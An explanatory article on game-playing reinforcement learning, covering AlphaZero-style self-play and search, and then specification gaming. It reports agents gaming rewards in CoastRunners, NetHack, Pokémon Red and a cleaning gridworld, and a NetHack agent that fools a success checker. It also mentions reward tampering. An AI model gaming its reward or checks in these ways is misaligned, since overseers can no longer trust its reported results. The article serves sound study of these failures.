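# Specification gaming in game-playing reinforcement learning, and how far learned self-play strategies are understood

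## How programs learn games: reward, self-play and search

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself so that high numbers become more likely. Researchers have favoured games for testing the method since the early 1990s, because a game has clear rules and a computer can play it millions of times. Programs built this way now beat the best humans at backgammon, chess, shogi and Go. But two problems arise from the way these programs are trained. Some earn a high score without doing what their designers intended, which researchers call specification gaming. Others play the intended game superbly, but the people who built them cannot say how the programs choose their moves.

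### Reward, policy and return

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a *state* $s$, such as a board position, and picks an *action* $a$, such as a legal move. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the *reward* $r$. A human designer writes the *reward function*, the rule that produces this number. The agent's *policy* $\pi$ maps each state to an action, usually by assigning a probability to each possible action. In most modern programs the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) and most of the field use these symbols.

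The next reward alone is a poor guide, since a good move may pay off only much later. Training therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes at the next step, but adds about 3.5 if it comes ten steps after that. The same position can lead to different endings because of dice, opponents and the policy's own randomness, so training raises the *expected return*, the average return over those endings weighted by their probability. The *value* of a state under the policy is the expected return from that state, $V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$.

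Reward, return and value are simple in board games. The reward is zero until the last move, then +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Designers usually set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes discounting, so the return is the result of the game and the value of a position is its predicted result. In video games, points may arrive many times a minute, or the one reward that matters may be so far off that an untrained agent almost never reaches it. Designers often respond with reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards to make a hard task learnable.

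### One training cycle of AlphaZero

Chess programs have long had two parts, a search that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For most of that time, experts wrote the evaluation function by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, kept the search but learned everything else from games against itself.

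AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The *policy head* gives $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for every possible move. The *value head* gives $v$, a prediction of the result between −1 and +1. Training starts from random parameters, so at first both outputs are arbitrary.

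Before each move the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every point taking the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, $P$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total count over all moves, and $c$ is a constant. The search therefore favors a move if it has led to good results so far, or if the policy head gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates the position, and the search includes that value in the average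 of every move along the path. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move of its training games.

Suppose the policy head gives a quiet developing move a probability of 60 per cent and a knight sacrifice 5 per cent. Early simulations mostly follow the quiet move, but a few try the sacrifice. The positions that follow the sacrifice repeatedly receive high values, so the search selects that move more often. By the end, 560 of the 800 simulations have gone through the sacrifice. The search outputs new move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, in proportion to these counts, which raises the sacrifice from the network's 5 per cent to 70 per cent. Bold $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ denotes a search result, whereas the earlier $\pi$ meant any policy.

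The program picks its move at random according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, then does the same for the other side with the same network. That is self-play. Some deliberate noise in the starting probabilities makes the search try moves that the network would otherwise ignore. At the end of the game the rules give a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1, and every position in the game becomes a training example, with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$ as the right answers. The parameters then move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss

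$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts. A prediction of 0.2 in a game that ended in a loss gives a penalty of 1.44. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's, so it raises the probability of the sacrifice from 5 per cent towards 70. The last term, whose $c$ is a separate constant, keeps the parameters from growing large. The updated network is used immediately in the next games, where the search starts from better proposals and uses its 800 simulations on better lines.

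AlphaZero's self-play training starts with random predictions, but it can improve because the search has the exact rules of the game. A simulation that reaches checkmate gets a true score whatever the network predicts. The value head can first learn to evaluate positions just before the end of the game. The search can then use those evaluations a few moves earlier, so the network learns about positions progressively closer to the opening.

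DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 44 million games of chess over nine hours and 21 million games of Go over 34 hours. The chess version then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 28 and drawing the other 72. It lost 24 of a further 1,200 games that began from twelve openings popular with human players.

### Visits and ratings

Each simulation adds one *visit*, and visits per move are the usual measure of search effort. A program with no search plays directly from its policy head. Results about KataGo, an open-source Go program, are hard to interpret without the visit count because its strength depends heavily on search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest KataGo network then available played about as well as a top-100 European player without search, and far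 better than any human at 4,096 visits.

Strength itself comes in Elo ratings, a scale that chess players devised for one another. If players A and B have ratings $e_A$ and $e_B$, the expected score of A, with a draw as half a point, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(e_B - e_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points predicts an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 predicts about 91 per cent. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met, directly or through a chain of shared opponents. The formula also ranks all players on a single scale, so it cannot represent a weak player who tends to beat one particular strong player. Elo therefore does not measure a program's exploitability, which is roughly how much an opponent could gain by preparing for that program alone.

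### The programs and how they learned

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, showed that a program could reach the level of strong human experts through self-play. Its small network predicted the winner from each position. After each move, training adjusted the prediction for the previous position slightly towards the prediction for the new one.

Programs took much longer to beat the best players at Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Plaat recalls that experts at the time thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate the moves of human experts, then improved by playing against itself. A separate value network learned to predict the winners of these self-play games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting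 from random play. A new network took over generating the self-play games only after it had won 55 per cent of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero removed this check, trained one network continuously, and extended the method to chess and shogi.

DeepMind never released those programs, so most outside research uses two open-source descendants, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess. KataGo follows the AlphaZero recipe but adds some hand-designed input features and changes that reduce the computation needed for training, such as extra outputs that predict who will own each point of the board. Wang and colleagues estimated that training its networks of that time took more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Leela Chess Zero also follows the AlphaZero recipe. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its training in almost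 the same terms as AlphaZero's, with the policy head learning to predict the search's visit counts and the value head learning to predict the final result. The version studied in that paper is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a word.

Two programs for real-time video games used no tree search. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play, mostly against its current self and partly against older versions. Its shaped reward gave points for things like gold and kills as well as for winning. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II first from recordings of human games and then in a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the others. It reached the game's top human rank the same year.

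### Where the strongest programs stand in 2026

Stockfish is still the best chess program, although it has changed since AlphaZero beat a hand-written version of it. Chessdom reports that it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 29th season, held from January to April 2026, by 59 to 41 against a newcomer, Reckless. That was its twelfth season title in a row. By the Elo formula, the score corresponds to a gap of about 63 points. Leela, the losing finalist in most recent seasons, did not reach the final. Sandmann and colleagues call Leela the strongest neural chess engine, but this is true only if "neural" excludes Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with a compact neural network of its own. Self-play contributed indirectly to that network, because Leela learned by self-play and, according to the Stockfish 19 release notes, a Leela network scored all of the hundreds of billions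 of training positions. The notes credit the new version with up to 44 more Elo points. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the program is stronger than any human, even on old or cheap hardware.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game match against the program KataGo. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, so Shin began each game with a two-stone handicap and had a time advantage. A Chinese match report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), puts the two stones at about 17 points of territory and says that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had twenty seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by four and a half points. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reported that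 he won the third by eleven and a half. In the second game Shin chose an opening that settled much of the board early, then protected his lead, so he won through sound play and a head start. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that KataGo at that speed is about two stones stronger than the best human.

KataGo's developers have since released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks misread complicated fights less often than earlier ones and run at nearly the same speed.

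### Two kinds of surprise

A player trained this way can learn to pursue the wrong goal. Training treats any behaviour that raises the total reward as an improvement, whether or not the designer intended it. In chess and Go the reward is the result of the game, which leaves little room for error, although someone still has to turn the rules into code. AlphaZero's Go games, for example, were scored under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which suit computers but are not normally used by human players. The reward can diverge from the intended outcome much more easily in a video game that awards points, or under a shaped reward like OpenAI Five's.

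A program can also pursue the intended goal by means that nobody understands. AlphaZero's loss function rewards accurate forecasts and agreement with the search, but it doesn't limit which features of a position the network may use. Training produces a set of parameters with no explanation of how they work. Professionals at first took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol for a mistake. Its developers could point to the training procedure and the search statistics, but to very little that showed how one led to the other. There is no comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning yet. Plaat leaves that to future work and attributes most of the field's famous advances to experiment and engineering.

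## What specification gaming is, and what it is not

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its main example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, because stacking the block raises that face. The agent instead flipped the red block over, which also raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it accurately.

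Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards in the specification, along with the main reward function, so in a game it also covers the scoring code and the simulator. Their definition does not require the agent to know that it is cheating.

Specification gaming is also commonly called "reward hacking", but researchers disagree about what the second term covers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use it only for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, even by a model that has finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and reward hacking as a closely related one that targets the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. For agents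 that learn a game by reinforcement learning, the two terms usually describe the same behaviour.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, sorts such cases by where the flaw lies. In some, the reward is wrong, so an agent that plays within the rules scores well without pursuing the goal. In others, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a bug or omission that lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers usually fix a flawed reward by rewriting it and a flawed environment by patching the simulator.

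Dharna and colleagues call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. For example, giving points for items along a path encourages progress if collected items don't come back. If they do, the agent can stay in one place and collect them forever. A designer could blame the points or the returning items, and changing either would solve the problem. Krakovna and colleagues trace simulator exploits to false assumptions about how the simulator works, which designers usually make without noticing.

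*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalises the problem of a flawed environment by comparing two versions of an environment under the same reward. It calls the pair exploitable if one policy beats another in the first version but loses to it in the second. A flaw too small to matter when only near-term rewards count can matter a great deal when distant rewards count too. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the simulator misplaces at most 0.1 per cent of the probability of what happens next. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the paper proves that the simulator and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders with both differences in return above about 0.09. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and that bound rises to about 9.

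Krakovna and colleagues also describe *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with whatever produces its reward, such as the computer that stores the reward function. An agent confined to a game simulator normally cannot do this.

### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

Designers often reward a proxy because the outcome they want is too rare to learn from or too hard to write down. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to bring an amulet back to the surface. Untrained agents never do this, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Their paper cites *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

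Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this warning into a formal definition. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward that the designer really cares about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the reward used in training. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

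$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no gain on this proxy reduces the number of clean rooms.

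Small changes in the rooms' true values can also determine whether a proxy is hackable. If the kitchen is worth 2 and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5, a proxy that counts all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The safe examples depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Most learning agents assign probabilities to actions, so they have infinitely many possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is *equivalent* to the true reward, meaning that both rank every policy in the same order, or if one of the two rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

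A game with one move and two actions, finishing a race or circling, shows the possibilities. A policy is then a single number $p$, the probability of finishing. If the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 for circling, the true return is $p$. Here are three possible proxies:

| Proxy reward for finishing | Proxy reward for circling | Proxy return | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | $3 + 2p$ | Equivalent |
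| 5 | 5 | $5$ | Trivial |
| 5 | 6 | $6 - p$ | Hackable |

With the last proxy, a policy that finishes 80 per cent of the time has a proxy return of 5.2, and one that finishes 20 per cent of the time has 5.8. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.6 and lowers the true return by 0.6. These three cases are the only ones possible, because the proxy return is a straight line in $p$ and so can only rise, stay level or fall as $p$ increases.

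The result also holds in larger games, where two rewards can differ in many more ways. The proof is simplest if the agent may toss a weighted coin before each game to decide which policy to play. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both. If the agent plays the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, both returns rise steadily as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.

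Any other policy has a proxy return that matches the mixture's at some $\lambda$, say 0.3, and a true return that matches the mixture's at a possibly different $\lambda$, say 0.7. The mixture at 0.5 then has a higher proxy return than this policy but a lower true return, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. The two values of $\lambda$ must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues need a harder proof for agents that choose afresh at every step, which uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state.

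The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom was safe when the cleaning robot had only eight policies, but it also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

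The theorem still applies if we consider only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy return, or only the set of all nearly deterministic policies. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues concluded that every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that they had missed. In the two-action game, for example, if the only policies are "always finish" and "always circle", every proxy is equivalent, trivial or hackable because all the policies lie on a single line. The corrected theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer still has to work out whether a particular proxy is safe.

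These results show that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts even a tiny loss of true return as hacking and includes policies that no learning algorithm is likely to reach. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and the proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, which is whether training on the proxy will produce a worse policy than the one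 they already have.

The true return often rises early in training and falls later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state, and together these points fill a solid with flat faces. Every reward function defines an uphill direction in this solid. If the uphill directions of the proxy and the true reward are fairly close, early training improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can only move along it. The direction that still raises the proxy may then lower the true reward, so a loss becomes more likely as training continues.

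### Shaping rewards that cancel

Reward shaping deliberately creates a proxy by adding rewards for progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that shows how this can go wrong. They rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

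Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and going back costs about as much as the bonus was worth.

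For example, an agent might cycle through three states, from A to B to C and back to A, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6. Without discounting, the three moves earn +3, +3 and −6, so a lap earns nothing. If the designer had instead given a reward of 3 for each forward move and no penalty for the return to A, every lap would have earned 6. The rewards also cancel with a discount factor of 0.9. The moves then earn 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and discounting the second and third to the start of the lap gives 2.7 + 2.16 − 4.86 = 0.

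Over a longer path, every potential between the first state and the last cancels in the same way. If the game goes on forever with discounting, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The sum is the same for an undiscounted game that ends, as long as the final state has a potential of zero. The sum does not depend on what the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original one.

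Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. To use another kind of shaping safely, a designer therefore has to know something about the particular game.

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward, including any flaws. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent with such shaping on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The real task was to carry dirt to a bin, but a sensor gave points for cells that did not look dirty, and the agent could put a rug over the dirt. It finished with a sensor score of 23 out of 24 and had put no dirt in the bin. Before training, Osei had tried two hand-written policies on 20 layouts. One covered the dirt and scored 24.0, while the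 other delivered it to the bin and averaged 23.9, so the sensor reward gave the agent almost no reason to prefer real cleaning.

### Four things that are not specification gaming

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces small test environments with two scores. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers want. The paper defines a specification problem as one where the two differ, and a robustness problem as one where they are the same but the agent still does badly. Comparing the two scores helps separate specification gaming from several other behaviours.

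An unexpected but legitimate strategy scores well on both the specified reward and the designers' intended goal. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol helped it win the game, which was what its designers wanted. Unusually large bets likewise helped Libratus, a poker program, beat champion players in 2017. Surprise is therefore poor evidence of specification gaming, although it is a good reason to check the outcome.

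In an ordinary training failure, the agent scores badly on the reward it was trained on, perhaps because it explored too little or settled on a mediocre policy. More training or a better algorithm may help, but either could make specification gaming worse. The two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested showed the pattern that marks gaming in the specification problems. With some tuning, both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score.

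Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from specification gaming, because in both cases a competent agent behaves in an unwanted way. In goal misgeneralisation, however, the training reward was correct. The agent learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward during training, and it pursues that goal in new situations where the intended goal requires different behaviour. Scoring the behaviour with the original reward function usually distinguishes the two problems, because specification gaming gets a high score and goal misgeneralisation a low one.

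Exploiting an opponent's weakness is usually not specification gaming. If the designers want victories and reward them, a program that wins by steering its opponent into a position the opponent misjudges has done what they wanted. The opponent has a robustness problem, which is how Leike and colleagues classify vulnerability to adversaries. But if the designers wanted a strong all-round player and trained it against only one opponent, beating that opponent was a proxy for general strength. A policy that wins only by a trick that works on no other opponent has gamed that proxy.

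### Deciding what the designers intended

Calling a behaviour specification gaming assumes that the designers intended some outcome. Designers don't think of most of the things an agent might do, so critics can object that the designers had no intention about the behaviour they later call gaming. Leike and colleagues raise a version of this objection against their own work. In one of their environments, an agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes them all look that way. The researchers ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution such as turning on a sprinkler.

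An observer can judge this case easily. The designers hadn't thought about buckets or sprinklers, but they wanted wet tomato plants, which the sprinkler provides and the bucket doesn't. People can know what result they want without foreseeing every way to reach it. Most reported cases are like this, because the designers had a goal, such as finishing a race or stacking a block, before training began.

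It is harder for the agent, which may see only the reward. Leike and colleagues accept that a pure reinforcement learner will be vulnerable to the bucket, and suggest giving the agent more information. Some methods let it learn about a state's reward from several sources, including while it is in a different state, so it can notice corrupt observations. Another method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers want, and has the agent ask a person when the evidence is unclear.

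In some cases the designers have no settled view even of the result they want. An agent that reaches the end of a level through a gap in a wall has completed the level, but whether it has gamed the specification depends on whether the designers wanted a fast finish or skilful play, and they may never have decided. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count behaviour as gaming if it is unintended by a model's "developers or users", and those groups can also disagree. The definition of Skalse and colleagues can't be used to settle such disputes, because it takes the true reward as given. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, from the flipped block to AlphaGo's move, with no objective way to divide it. The objection is right about these borderline cases, where people have to make a new decision about the task's purpose before they can call a behaviour gaming.

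Whether the same behaviour counts as a problem also depends on the purpose of the experiment. Researchers often use Atari video games to test which learning algorithm earns the most reward. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a loophole does no harm in such tests, and that finding one is a sign of a capable algorithm. But an engineer who needs a stack of blocks has no use for a flipped block, however well the algorithm worked. The fault lies in the specification, so improving the algorithm will not remove it. A stronger algorithm may even find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a reward function that once produced the intended behaviour can fail with a better algorithm.

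## Agents that collect points instead of playing the game

A video game's score is a convenient reward function, but game designers choose it for human players, who already know that they are in a race or on a quest. An agent has only the points to go by. In the cases below, the game runs as its makers intended, and the problem arises because researchers use its score, or a bonus of their own, to measure good play.

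### CoastRunners

In 2016 OpenAI included CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, in an internal benchmark for learning algorithms. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains what went wrong. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

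The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timing this to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20 per cent above that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course in the normal way, so someone had to watch the boat to see that it wasn't racing.

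Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies but did not report trying any of them on CoastRunners. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's runs, and they suggested that very little feedback might have been enough. An agent could also infer a common-sense reward from many similar games, but it might infer the wrong one. For example, if driving off the road carries only a small penalty in most racing games, the agent may treat it as a minor fault in a game where it is disastrous.

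### When a loop is worth more than finishing

A bonus for finishing seems an obvious repair, but its size has to be right. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that finishing earns a single bonus $B$ and ends the game, while circling earns a reward $r$ every $T$ steps for ever. If the first $r$ arrives immediately, the return from circling is

$$r + \gamma^{T} r + \gamma^{2T} r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

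A boat at the finishing line can take $B$ immediately. Circling is still worth more if $r/(1-\gamma^T) > B$, which for a bonus larger than $r$ means

$$\gamma > \left(1 - \frac{r}{B}\right)^{1/T}$$

With $r = 10$, $T = 20$ and $B = 100$, the preference reverses at a discount factor of about 0.9947. The last column of the table shows the discounted value of the same bonus for a boat 300 steps from the finish line.

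| Discount factor | Circling | Bonus now | Bonus in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 100 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 54.9 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 0.997 | 171.5 | 100 | 40.6 |
| 0.999 | 504.8 | 100 | 74.1 |

A low discount factor makes the loop less valuable, but it shrinks the distant bonus even faster. For the boat 300 steps from the finish, circling is worth more than finishing at every discount factor. Finishing would be worth more at some discount factor only if the bonus exceeded about 420.

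When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the value of a loop is roughly its reward per step, $r/T$, multiplied by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.997$ the horizon is about 333 steps and the loop earns 0.5 per step, which gives 167, close to the exact figure. A designer can use this approximation to check a planned bonus against any loop they know about. A time limit also caps the value of a loop. Without discounting, circling overtakes the bonus of 100 at the eleventh hit, so it can't beat the bonus in a game that ends before then.

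### Camping in NetHack

The NetHack Challenge of 2021, in which agents stayed on the game's early levels, accepted both trained and hand-written programs. The organisers ranked entries first by the number of games won, then by median score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No program came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the order.

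The organisers had some reason to trust the score, since human runs that win the game average 6.98 million points and the best entry had a median of 5,300. But they also knew that a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and that some experts deliberately keep their score low while trying to win.

After the contest they analysed up to 12,288 games from each of the top teams, counting which dungeon levels the agents reached and how they died. Some agents stayed on the top levels, and others ended their games early once they passed a certain score. This helped under the contest's rules because each program had to play many kinds of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer, and a good median depended on getting decent scores from these too. Staying near the surface protected the weak characters from dangerous monsters. It probably also starved them, because an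 agent that doesn't explore runs out of food, and many of the characters died after fainting from hunger.

Dharna and colleagues describe camping as something the agents learned, but the competition report suggests that people were responsible for at least part of it. Hambro and colleagues call the restriction to the top levels intentional, and hand-written programs took the first three places overall. The best entry in the neural category also mostly stayed on the first level, but it had learned only how to fight, and its rules for exploring were written by hand. The contest is therefore good evidence that the score was a poor proxy, but weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning finds without human help.

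Nothing fixed the problem during the contest, but the organisers proposed that future rankings count achievements on the way to winning. Researchers have partly followed that advice. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on changes in the NetHack score, but it also reports a separate progress measure taken from BALROG, a 2025 benchmark.

Rewarding a milestone directly can also go wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in which an agent had to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The researchers added a reward based on a language model's judgement of what looks like progress, and the agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40 per cent of games. Recordings showed that it stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold. This made its character hallucinate, so the monsters it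 saw kept changing appearance at random. Often, a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as reaching it. Earlier, weaker methods had never found this trick.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

In Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game, the player travels across a large map to train a team of creatures and defeat a series of opponents called gym leaders. Victories are too rare for an untrained agent to learn from, so the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded an agent for seeing something new. The training program compared each new screen with shrunken copies of earlier ones. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the new screen.

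The agent soon left its starting room and went outdoors, so the reward seemed to work. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden found animated water, flowers and people walking about there. Their movements kept producing screens that the program had not stored, so standing still earned rewards more easily than walking to the next town.

Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that the fix was easy. Raising the threshold for novelty stopped the animations from earning repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, after 50,000 hours of play the agent could beat the first gym leader but still could not find its way through the Mt. Moon cave.

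With a higher threshold, new places that resemble old ones also earn nothing. In *PokemonRedExperiments*, Whidden (writing as PWhiddy) later replaced the screen comparison with a reward for reaching new map coordinates. Flowers don't change the agent's coordinates, and a map has a limited number of coordinates to collect.

### The noisy TV

Researchers call this trap the *noisy-TV problem*, after an imaginary agent that seeks novelty and ends up in front of a television showing static. It affects a common type of reward known as curiosity. A second network, the predictor, learns to forecast what the agent will see next, and the agent earns more when the forecast is worse:

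$$r = -\log p(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the state $s'$ that followed. In a familiar corridor, the predictor gives the correct next state a probability near 1, so the reward falls towards zero and the agent has a reason to go elsewhere. But suppose a television switches at random between eight equally likely channels. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel a probability of only 1/8, so the agent earns a reward of $\log 8$, or about 2.08, at every change of channel, however long it has been watching.

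Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this television in a simulated maze in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The maze had nine rooms, and the only outside reward was in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. Agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action to change its channel, the curious agents learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

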